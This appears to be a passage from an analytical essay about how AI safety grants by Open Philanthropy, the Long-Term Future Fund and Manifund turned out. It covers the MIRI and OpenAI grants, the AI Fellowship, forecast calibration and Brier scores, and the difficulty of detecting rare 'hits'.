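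MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer discussions, whether or not the research was going well. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence, because good work would have received them too. MIRI (2016) later called the criticisms reasonable and wrote that they mostly matched its predictions, which it had made with low confidence. Open Philanthropy had also asked for papers by newer staff to learn what the next few hires might add. That was sensible for deciding on a larger grant, but it may have excluded some of MIRI's best work.

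### Why MIRI got $500,000 anyway

Open Philanthropy's staff thought they could defend giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000 because it seemed to signal most accurately that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to endorse it fully. The grant was a small part of the roughly $11 million in AI grants that Karnofsky reported for that year in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. He could not yet point to any tangible impact from those grants.

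Christiano had thought about the relevant problems for longer than the other advisers and was also the most optimistic about MIRI. One reason for the grant was that the staff took this as a sign they might be missing something. They also expected the grant to increase the number of careful safety researchers and the variety of their approaches, and they hoped that MIRI's new research agenda on machine learning would go better than the old one.

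Other reasons concerned MIRI's past. It had been writing in depth about how to give AI systems the right values since at least 2001, when very few others were. It had inspired or helped researchers whom Open Philanthropy considered useful, and its staff thought MIRI might do more good in ways nobody could predict. They also counted part of the grant as payment for the time MIRI had spent on the review.

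Uncertainty about a poor review could justify funding almost any unusual research that experts dislike, but MIRI stood out because it had noticed an important problem early. Open Philanthropy relied more on that record and on the shortage of similar organisations than on the papers its reviewers had examined closely. A trait-based heuristic that scored only papers would have rejected MIRI, but one that gave points for working on a neglected problem before others did might have accepted it.

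### The review of "Logical Induction"

The following year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the first grant, and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction".

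Logical induction is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Someone who has not computed the billionth digit of pi can reasonably assign a 10% chance that it is a seven. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from the axioms. MIRI's method treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the prices change as the method finds more proofs. The prices count as reasonable if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

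The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. Both the field and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered the reviewer outstanding. The staff had not previously found anyone so qualified who was as excited about MIRI's research. The advisers were still sceptical on balance, but the staff now saw a stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". They had also made more AI grants by then, so they worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

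Logical induction was already one of the five results in the 2016 review. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so no outsider assessed it, but Dewey and Christiano had seen a presentation and written reviews. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gained a respected outsider's opinion of work it already knew about.

For a hits-based funder, one expert's enthusiasm can matter more than a mediocre average rating. If a project has a 5% chance of enormous success, most experts may reasonably expect it to fail, and the one who sees how it could succeed may have the most useful information. But a funder who asks enough people will eventually find someone who loves almost any project. If each qualified reader has a 5% chance of loving a mediocre result, the chance that at least one of 15 readers loves it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. So the value of the review depends on both how good the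 reviewer was and how many people Open Philanthropy had asked.

### What became of MIRI's research

MIRI changed its main line of research in the same year. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, it focused primarily on a new, engineering-heavy set of alignment projects from 2017 to 2020, instead of Agent Foundations. It kept most of this work private. The grant was for general support, so MIRI was free to make the change, but Open Philanthropy could learn little about the new projects from a review of logical induction.

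In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". His verdict applied to the private work begun in 2017, not to Agent Foundations or logical induction. He and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in the project to make it MIRI's main effort. Soares did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory.

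Open Philanthropy's support had continued to grow. Good Ventures lists a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years, and MIRI reported receiving $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff had expected to stop renewing support within two or three years unless they saw a stronger case for the value of MIRI's research. It is hard to see how research that was mostly private could have made that case, at least to outsiders.

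Opinions of the Agent Foundations work differ, and most of the favourable ones come from MIRI. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also thought the later research push was the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. MIRI's 2024 update describes progress on alignment, "including at MIRI", as small compared with what the problem requires. The research may have been good work for a small team and still have done little to lower the risk.

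The advisers' scepticism in 2016 now looks more justified. They had thought Agent Foundations especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI by about 2036. Deep learning is behind all of today's leading systems, and when MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put human-level AI nine years away, in about 2032. If that forecast is roughly right, the research has little time left to become useful. But a hits-based funder could have accepted the advisers' view and still made the grant, because the research might help if AI took longer.

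MIRI's biggest influence may have come from its communication and policy work, which the reviewers never assessed and which their ratings of five mathematical results would not have predicted. In 2016 Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's undiplomatic communication as a risk because it had sometimes made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of safety. MIRI has since made communication and policy its top priorities. In 2023 Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an international halt to large AI training runs was the magazine's most visited web page for a week, and MIRI's chief executive took part in a US Senate forum on AI. This campaign could make the grants a hit or count against them, depending on whether one thinks it does good or harm.

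### OpenAI and a seat on the board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. The sum was 60 times MIRI's first grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the grant's benefits would come mainly from a partnership between the two organisations, and less from the research it funded. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

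OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. Its staff wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. They thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. They considered it fairly likely that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than any group working only on safety. They also found it very hard to plan ten years ahead, and expected a close relationship to help them react to whatever happened.

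The grant page also disclosed some personal relationships. Amodei and Christiano, two of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers, were by then researchers at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates, so people with a stake in OpenAI may have helped to choose it. Karnofsky had accepted such ties in his 2016 essay. Disclosure at least let readers discount the advice, but in August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such relationships by default.

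The advisers' prediction was nevertheless right. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and became one of the most important AI companies in the world. Open Philanthropy planned to ask in later reviews whether OpenAI was still among the few leading research groups, and it clearly is. It also planned to ask whether the partnership had led OpenAI to do anything differently, which is much harder to answer because a director's influence consists largely of private conversations.

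Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and Toner lost her seat.

Critics of the grant see this as evidence that the board seat brought little control. They also argue that Open Philanthropy's support made OpenAI look safer than it was, encouraged people who cared about safety to work there, and funded a company trying to build the technology they feared. Some think losing the seat with little resistance was the bigger mistake, because they saw it as the most valuable thing the grant had bought.

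Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, before the failed dismissal. He said the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time. He agreed that faster progress in AI was bad, all else equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set some important precedents.

Another defence appears in the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. A commenter who had looked at the correspondence wrote that OpenAI had not depended on the grant, and that Altman had been happy to have Open Philanthropy involved but would not have minded if it declined. On this account, OpenAI would have grown about as fast without the money. That weakens the charge that the grant sped up AI, but it also means the money itself did little good. The grant could still have mattered through Karnofsky's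 influence on the board, which the same commenter thought was hard to establish, or through the effect of Open Philanthropy's association on OpenAI's reputation.

The grant shows that predicting which organisation will matter is a different skill from predicting where a funder's involvement will make a difference. Open Philanthropy was good at the first, but whether it was also good at the second is still disputed, and people who know the case well disagree even about whether its involvement did good or harm. Anyone testing a scoring rule on past grants would have to label this one a hit, a failure or a disaster, and the rule's apparent accuracy would depend partly on that choice.

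### The fellowship for doctoral students

The Open Phil AI Fellowship bet on people at the start of their careers, offering students up to five years of support for a PhD in AI or machine learning. It used the same four criteria to select every class: academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. Fellows were free to decide which research would be most valuable.

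Competition for the Open Phil AI Fellowship was intense. Open Philanthropy chose seven fellows from more than 180 applicants in 2018, at a cost of about $1.2 million (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2018), and eight from more than 175 in 2019. It chose ten from more than 380 in 2020 (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2020) and four from 397 in 2021. Eleven more in 2022 brought the total to 40 fellows and about $8.7 million.

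Karnofsky hoped that the fellows would become some of the best AI safety researchers. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, he described the first class as some of the best AI researchers "flat out, for their career stage". He also wanted the award to show other scientists that AI safety was a good career move. If it did, it would also have affected students who never received it.

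Several members of the 2020 class became prominent in AI safety. Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and MIRI's 2024 update lists it among the events that seemed pivotal in getting people to take the danger seriously. Ethan Perez led early work on using one language model to find harmful behaviour in another, and later ran alignment research at Anthropic. Alex Tamkin also went to Anthropic, where he studied how people use AI systems and how they affect society. Peter Henderson became a professor at Princeton and worked on AI safety, law and policy. Others moved further from alignment, including Cody Coleman, who co-founded a company that helps businesses search their images and videos.

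The best-known member of the 2018 class, Noam Brown, became famous mainly for making AI more capable. He joined OpenAI and helped develop its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Aditi Raghunathan became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where she studies why machine learning models fail in unfamiliar conditions and how to make them more reliable. Her work is useful for safety, though much of it would also count as ordinary machine learning research. A funder who defined a hit as scientific success would rate this class very highly, but one who counted only alignment progress would probably prefer the 2020 class.

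These students might have done just as well without the award. When Brown became a fellow, he had helped create Libratus, the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker. Chris Maddison had been a founding member of the AlphaGo project, whose program defeated a world champion at Go. Both men had won best-paper awards at a leading conference. Ruth Fong and Clare Lyle were Rhodes scholars. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), the 2021 call for applications, welcomed students who already had funding, so the money may have changed little for some fellows.

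The same problem applies to their choice of subject. Hendrycks was already trying to identify what safe AI would require and to measure whether models shared human values when he won the fellowship. People interested in the long-term effects of AI are probably more likely to go into alignment, but they are also more likely to do so without help. Selecting for that interest would then raise the fellowship's apparent success rate and reduce its counterfactual impact.

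If four of ten fellows go on to do important alignment research, and three of ten equally strong applicants do the same without the award, the programme is responsible for about one of the four. The average cost in 2020 was $230,000 per fellow, or $2.3 million for ten, and one extra leading researcher for that amount might still be an excellent result. But nobody can estimate how many extra researchers the programme produces by looking only at the fellows' careers.

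Open Philanthropy rejected more than 1,100 applications between 2018 and 2021. It could compare the later careers of the applicants who came closest to winning with those of the fellows who only just got in. This would help show whether the award changed what people did. Comparing the strongest applicants with the weaker ones would show whether the selectors could recognise future alignment researchers. They may have been very good at that even if the award made no difference.

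### How staff forecasts turned out

Open Philanthropy's staff also made forecasts that were easier to check. When they recommended a grant, they could add predictions with a probability and a date, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in two more European countries by January 2018. Some predictions were about opinions, such as an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 forecasts made by March 2022. Of the 1,345 ready for scoring, staff had marked 382 as true and 361 as false. They could not assess another 115 and had not yet scored the remaining 487.

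Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Open Philanthropy published the results at each level of confidence:

| Stated probability | Scored forecasts | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
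| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The forecasts were fairly well calibrated overall. Calibration was worst for near-certain forecasts, but there were only eight of those, of which five came true. The forecasts at both ends of the table suggest mild overconfidence, since unlikely events happened slightly more often than predicted and very likely ones less often.

About half of the scored forecasts came true, so a grantmaker who answered 50% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the grants. A forecaster also needs resolution, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't.

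The Brier score reflects both abilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a grantmaker gives a 70% chance that a charity will hire two researchers by the end of the year. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the charity does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts, and always saying 50% gives 0.25.

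Open Philanthropy's average Brier score was 0.217. Prieto's workshop slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), break this down as 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250. The 0.004 is the penalty for imperfect calibration, the 0.037 is the credit for resolution, and the 0.250 reflects how uncertain the events were to begin with. Perfect resolution would have earned a credit of 0.25, so the staff got only about 15% of what was possible. They would have earned about the same credit by sorting the events into two equal groups, one in which 69% came true and another in which 31% did.

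The score was close to the 0.21 that untrained volunteers achieved in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers answered different questions and could update their forecasts, while the grantmakers made each forecast only once. Most of the grantmakers' forecasts took only seconds or minutes. More effort might have improved them, but Prieto was unsure that it would be worth the time. He also found no sign that the staff became more accurate over the years.

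Distant forecasts did about as well as near ones. But around 49% of the forecasts covered two years or less and only 13% covered four years or more, so there was little evidence about the periods over which Karnofsky expected hits to appear. Prieto suspected that staff avoided long-range questions when the answer seemed too uncertain. If so, the result shows that staff could find some predictable events several years away, not that the distant future is as easy to predict as next year.

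The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, often using information from the grantee. Staff may have chosen easy questions or given themselves the benefit of the doubt in ambiguous cases, perhaps without noticing. Many of the unscored forecasts belonged to grants still active and up for possible renewal, so the scored ones may not be representative. The overall results also mix AI safety with very different causes such as farm animal welfare. Coefficient Giving does not seem to have published newer figures on its accuracy. Other funders have small records too. GiveWell (2024), for example, had results for 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made from 2021 to 2023.

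### Predicting milestones and predicting hits

Calibration on milestones is very weak evidence of skill at finding hits. Staff mostly predicted whether grantees would hire people, publish papers or win commitments, which happened about half the time, while hits are much rarer. Only 44 of the scored forecasts gave an event a probability of 10% or less, and those events were not necessarily important.

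The Brier score can also obscure how much better one forecaster is than another at identifying hits, which matters most to a hits-based funder. Suppose that two of 100 possible grants will be hits. One forecaster gives every grant a 2% chance. Another gives ten grants, including both future hits, a 20% chance and the other 90 no chance. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier scores are 0.0196 and 0.0160, a difference of less than 0.004. But a funder making ten grants would get both hits by following the second forecaster and an average of 0.2 hits by following the first, whose forecasts give no reason to choose one grant over another.

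Prieto also argued in his slides that good foresight does not guarantee good decisions, because an event's probability is unrelated to its importance. A forecast about a new office counts as much towards the accuracy score as one about a scientific breakthrough. He worried, too, that rewarding accuracy could easily lead staff to game the measure, since they chose and scored their own questions.

Even perfect forecasts of milestones would have left out much of what mattered about the MIRI and OpenAI grants. Someone could have correctly predicted in 2016 that a respected researcher would soon admire MIRI's work, or in 2017 that Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and that OpenAI would remain a leading laboratory. But these predictions wouldn't have shown whether logical induction would reduce the danger from AI, or whether Karnofsky's board seat would change what OpenAI did.

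Milestone forecasts can still improve grantmaking in more modest ways, by making vague phrases such as "seems likely" precise and by showing when a grantee has fallen short of what the funder expected. To learn whether its staff can spot hits, Coefficient Giving would need to ask them for the probability of a specific, very large success, record their answers for both funded and rejected applications, and wait for the results. If 2% of grants were hits, even 500 grants would produce only about ten.

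## The review of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 and 2019 grants

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers explained what they hoped each grant would achieve, so an outsider could later check the results. Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, checked the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Ozzie Gooen, who also works on forecasting, had suggested the review, and Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done one. The review covers obscure grants as well as famous ones, unlike the histories of MIRI's and OpenAI's grants.

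For the first of the two rounds, *November 2018* (2018), by EA Funds, the programme that houses the fund, lists five grants totalling $95,500, which the managers chose quickly to finish before the year-end giving season. In the April 2019 round, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after applications had closed, so the managers reopened them for two weeks. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, they recommended 23 grants. The fund paid for 21 of these, and private donors paid for the other two.

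Sempere's total of 28 grants matches the number the managers recommended rather than the 26 the fund paid for, so he seems to have included the two that private donors funded. Including them makes sense for testing the managers' judgement, but less sense for testing what the fund's money achieved. He left out the fund's earliest rounds, whose grants went mostly to established organisations and came without informative explanations. He also stopped before the August and November 2019 rounds, for which the Long-Term Future Fund and Habryka (2019) together list 28 more grantees.

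### How many grants succeeded

Sempere searched Google and two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, for traces of each grantee's work. He contacted few people and aimed for most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. By then every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He put 23 of the grants into five classes:

| Result | Grants | Money |
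|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He did not grade the other five, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

He later explained that he judged whether a grant had gone as "expected" by whether it had achieved the purpose in the managers' write-up, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed. A $10,000 grant and a $50,000 grant could therefore both count as successes while doing very different amounts of good. The scale also has no class for hits, so a project that slightly beat its plan would get the same grade as one that did a thousand times more good than anyone had hoped.

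Sempere described the outcome as "a 30 to 40% success rate" but didn't show how he arrived at that figure. Of the 23 grants he graded, 11 (48%) met or beat expectations. Including the five ungraded grants lowers the rate to 11 of 28, or 39%. His range fits better when success is measured by money, since those 11 grants received 41% of the money in the graded grants and 33% of the money in all 28. Excluding the six graded grants he could find little about raises the rate by number to 11 of 17, or 65%.

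One of the two assessments he published concerns Robert Miles, who got $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos were getting about 20,000 views each at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at seven cents a view if Miles received one such grant a year, although the published figures come to about eight. Miles also earned around $12,000 a year from supporters on the crowdfunding site Patreon, so the fund was not solely responsible for the videos. Sempere thought that even 30 cents a view would be cheap and rated the grant more successful than expected.

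But he also wrote that the grant's value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change in society, and he had no evidence on that. The grade is reasonable as a judgement that Miles reached far more people than before, but it doesn't measure whether any of them went on to make AI safer.

Readers cannot check most of the other grades. Sempere showed a longer version of the review to some of the fund's managers but decided not to publish it, because a bad grade could hurt someone who had taken a sensible risk and because some of his grades were speculative. This was considerate, and it may also have been necessary for getting honest grades. But people outside a small circle cannot compare the results with the managers' original reasons for each grant to see which indicators worked.

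### Success rates and hits

Sempere found the success rate a little disappointing but suggested it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. One commenter thought instead that so many good results meant the fund was being too cautious. Either could be right, since both bold and careless funders fail often.

A sample of 23 grants is too small to estimate the fund's hit rate precisely. If 2% of its grants are hits, the chance that the sample contains none is 0.98²³, or about 63%, so even a review that recognised every hit immediately would most likely have found none. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of finding none would be 0.9²³, or about 9%. Finding none would therefore be evidence against a very high hit rate, but rates of up to about 12% would still be compatible with it at the usual 95% confidence level. At a hit rate of 2%, a reviewer would need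 about 149 grants to have a 95% chance of seeing even one hit.

Ordinary successes reveal little about the rare cases that matter most. One commenter on the review noted that its results are consistent with a single grant producing 99% of all the good, and that grant could even be among those that fell short of Sempere's expectations. Another commenter wanted an extra class for grants that did extremely well, since a hits-based funder cares mainly about making at least one such grant. The commenter suggested Roam Research, a maker of note-taking software, as a possible member. But its $20,000 grant is in the November 2019 round that Habryka wrote up, just outside the review, and including it could change the whole record.

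A high success rate can even be a warning sign. Suppose that 98 of every 100 applications would do between zero and three units of good, with an average of one, and the other two would do 200 units each. A lottery would average (98 × 1 + 2 × 200) / 100 = 4.98 units per grant. A funder who always picked projects worth three units and missed the two worth 200 would succeed modestly every time but do less good than the lottery. A commenter who raised this possibility thought it implausible that the fund's choices were worse than random, and that seems right, since a lottery would also fund many hopeless applications. The example still shows why a funder can't use its success rate to decide whether to take more risk.

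A commenter noticed that, leaving aside the six unknown grants, the remaining 17 divide almost evenly into grants that did better than expected, as expected and worse than expected. The commenter took this as a sign that the managers had judged their grants' prospects well. But a hits-based funder who makes good estimates should expect most grants to do worse than their expected value. Nine in ten grants like Karnofsky's long shot, for example, would do so. An even split suggests either that most of these grants were fairly safe bets or that Sempere compared them with an ordinary good outcome. His description of how he graded suggests the second explanation. The managers' write-ups also rarely gave probabilities, so he usually had no forecast to score in the way Open Philanthropy later scored its staff's forecasts.

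### Grants with little public information

The six grants with very little information make up about a quarter of the 23 graded grants but 36% of the money, because they averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others. If all six succeeded, the success rate among the 23 would rise to 74%. If the outcomes of the five grants with conflicts of interest are also treated as unknown, the rate for all 28 could be anywhere from 39% to 79%.

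At first Sempere was inclined to count a grant as a failure if he could find no output from it. He changed his mind after following up on some of these grants and finding work that was unpublished, hard to find or difficult for an outsider to interpret. This matters especially in alignment, where researchers sometimes keep results private on purpose, as MIRI did from 2017 to 2020. A reviewer who relies on web searches will tend to give higher ratings to people who write online, and a funder who learned from such a review would soon choose applicants for their visibility.

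Asking grantees would be an obvious improvement. Sempere thought the fund could partly automate reviews like his using the reports grantees already sent to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Grantees have a reason to overstate their success, but someone could check a random sample of the reports, and even a biased account of an unpublished project is more useful than a search that finds nothing.

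### Applicants who had done similar work before

Sempere's most practical finding is that people with experience of the kind of work they proposed seem to have done significantly better. A reader of the private version agreed, adding that what mattered was whether grantees had already done something valuable, not whether they seemed prestigious. Sempere's finding supports Coefficient Giving's later claim that past performance predicts future results, and unlike that claim, it is based on a review of a defined set of alignment and related grants.

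The evidence is thin, though, because Sempere gave no figures and had only 17 grants with a clear result. If nine of those grantees had relevant experience and seven of them succeeded, while four of the other eight did, the success rates would be 78% and 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big, in the same direction, about one time in four. Sempere probably also knew about the grantees' earlier work when he graded the grants, and a good reputation can make an ambiguous result look better.

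Even if his finding is true, it could mislead a hits-based funder. His scale rewarded doing what was planned, and people who have done something before are more likely to do it again as planned. As with Open Philanthropy's fellows, some of them might have carried on without the money. Sempere saw the pattern as a model in which people first work for free, show that they can do it, and get paid later. He noted that this has tradeoffs but didn't list them. One is that it favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

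He was even more tentative about other patterns. Conferences and workshops generally took place as planned, perhaps because their plans were clearer from the start. Individuals did better than organisations, but there were few organisations. Most individual researchers produced visible results, and those who didn't seemed to have had vaguer plans. But he admitted that he might have been calling plans vague because they had failed, and other people with loosely defined plans had done well. There was only one grant for learning new skills, so he could conclude nothing about that type of grant, which the fund went on to make often.

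### What became of some of the alignment grants

Several of the projects are public enough to follow further, although Sempere's grades for them are not.

Alex Turner's grant is a good example of the difference between betting on a person and betting on a topic. Habryka backed him despite doubts about his topic, impact measures. Turner and his colleagues went on to prove that, in many simple settings, the best strategies for most goals involve gaining power and keeping options open. He later joined Google DeepMind, and he is now also known for research on steering language models by changing their internal activations, which his 2019 application did not mention. Judging the grant only on impact measures would leave out most of this work.

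It is less clear how much of it the $30,000 caused. Turner was already a third-year doctoral student with a teaching post, and according to the Long-Term Future Fund he had recently collaborated with DeepMind's safety team, so he would probably have stayed in alignment anyway. The money was meant to give him more time for research, and that effect is much harder to trace than his later career.

The fund gave MIRI $40,000 in November 2018 and $50,000 in April 2019. Its managers intended the November grant to support the research directions in MIRI's latest update, which they called "one promising approach to AI alignment research" in EA Funds' announcement. This mostly private research programme later disappointed Soares. The fund gave MIRI less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy did, so its grants are very unlikely to have determined whether the programme went ahead.

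Ought, a nonprofit that tried to put ideas from alignment research into practical use, got $10,000 and then $50,000. It later built Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Longterm Wiki's *Aiming to implement AI alignment concepts in real-world applications* lists a $5 million grant for Elicit in May 2022, so the managers had backed a team that later won support from a much larger funder. But Ought had already received $525,000 in May 2018, according to the same list, and the managers thought it had more trouble hiring than raising money. They made the first grant partly to show what kind of organisation they would support.

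The fund also continued to support Miles, giving him $121,575 in 2023 for a year of making videos and podcasts and building a community for newcomers to AI safety. The renewal shows that the managers still liked his work, and they may have had good reasons, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence about what his viewers did next. The AI Safety Camp, which brings aspiring researchers together to work on projects, also got a second grant, $29,000 for its fifth camp, only a few months after the first.

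None of these projects is a clear hit in the sense of having visibly reduced the danger from AI. Turner's and Miles's grants, which totaled $69,000, look like good value. For its strategy to work, the fund needs only a few much better results among hundreds of grants, and these 28 grants are too few to show whether it has had any.

### Sempere's ties to the fund

Sempere had been a grantee himself. EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020) records $41,337 for him to spend a year on independent research, partly with Gooen, who suggested the review. Sempere doesn't mention this grant in the review. Gooen had received $20,000 in the first of the two rounds under review and $70,000 in the second. Those grants may be among the five Sempere declined to grade, which he doesn't name.

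These connections gave him reasons to be kind to the fund, and he should have disclosed the grant. But I see little sign of favouritism in the results.

He called the outcome disappointing and judged that six of the 17 grants with clear results had fallen below expectations. A shared outlook may have biased him more than gratitude did. He belonged to the same community as the managers and many of the grantees, and two of the three places he searched were that community's forums.

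The head of EA Funds welcomed the review and raised the possibility of paying $2,000 for any later evaluation that was popular enough on the Effective Altruism Forum, regardless of its conclusions.

### Other ways of judging the fund

Sempere looked at results and mostly left aside what would have happened without the fund. A commenter on the April 2019 recommendations had instead tried to count the grants that no other funder or individual donor would have found, and arrived at 20 of 23, worth $673,150. The other three were donations to MIRI, Ought and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. A stricter count also excluded four grants that several people had criticised, including one for giving a Harry Potter fan fiction to mathematical olympiad medallists. That left 16 grants worth $535,150.

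The commenter inferred all this from the type of recipient and did not ask other funders what they would have done. Private donors soon paid for two of the 20, the olympiad books and a project to prevent burnout, so other money was evidently available for some of these projects. The fund may still deserve some credit, since the donor behind the burnout project knew about the application. A grant that nobody else would make may also be a bad one, as Zhang's later examples of adverse selection show.

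Asya Bergal, who joined the fund in 2020 and became its chair in 2021, looked back on its work when she stepped down in 2023. She thought its overall impact had been positive and named seven grantees that stood out to her, including Miles, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, the alignment podcast AXRP and the training programme MATS. Miles is the only one of the seven with a grant in the rounds that Sempere reviewed. Bergal knew far more about the grants than Sempere did, but she used no common measure of success and gave no matching list of failures. Berger also counts MATS among Open Philanthropy's successes, so adding up the two funders' successes would count it twice.

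Bergal's criticisms are more informative because she had less reason to make them. In 2020 the fund made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it made 263, worth about $9.1 million. Its managers generally worked on it for three to ten hours a week, and half of the applicants since January 2022 had waited more than 29 days for an answer. Managers also discussed grants with each other less, and Bergal described a shift from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She had no particular reason to think that grant quality had fallen. A former manager who replied to her was more worried about money moving mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

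To cope with the volume, Bergal had stopped requiring detailed public explanations and allowed some grants to go unreported. She argued that this let the fund make more good grants, although other people would learn somewhat less from it. That loss was considerable, because the fund had finally made enough grants in a single year for a review to have a good chance of including a hit. If 2% of grants are hits, 263 grants would contain about five, and the chance of none would be only about 0.5%. But the fund had just stopped routinely publishing the reasons for its grants, which such a review would need.

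In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), Giving What We Can, an organisation that advises donors, examined how the fund made its decisions. It concluded that the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but it wanted the fund to record better and more varied reasoning and to answer applicants faster. Giving What We Can recommended the fund to donors and gave it half the budget of its own fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. The other half went to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors.

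This was a comparison with the available alternatives, so it does not show that the grants achieved much. The researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) compared the two funds and found more room for improvement in the Long-Term Future Fund's process, but Townsend thought its grants were more likely to go to projects that would otherwise be unfunded. He could not justify preferring either fund. He also warned that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, a problem that a better process cannot remove. Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund were then part of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures, so this evaluation was not fully independent either.

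Giving What We Can has not extended its favourable verdict to the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. In *Effective Altruism Funds*, it explains that the new team works full-time and has a slightly different remit. EA Funds has agreed to a new evaluation in early 2027, when there should be some grants to examine, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). Those grants will be only a few months old, so the evaluators will again have to judge the process long before the results are clear.

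## Manifund's reviews of its own early grants

In 2025 and again in 2026, Manifund reviewed its past AI safety grants. It chose a few to discuss publicly, with names, amounts and reasons, whereas Sempere had tried to grade every grant in two Long-Term Future Fund rounds but kept most of his grades private. In both reviews, Manifund also asked readers for money for the next round of grants.

### Regranting in practice

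Manifund launched its regranting programme in 2023 with 14 regrantors, who got $50,000 to $400,000 each. An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million. The model came from the Future Fund, which gave away about $100 million in six months before its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. Regrantors must explain each grant publicly, and Manifund's staff check that it is genuine, legal and within the charity's mission. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors have made 331 grants to 201 projects, totalling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant.

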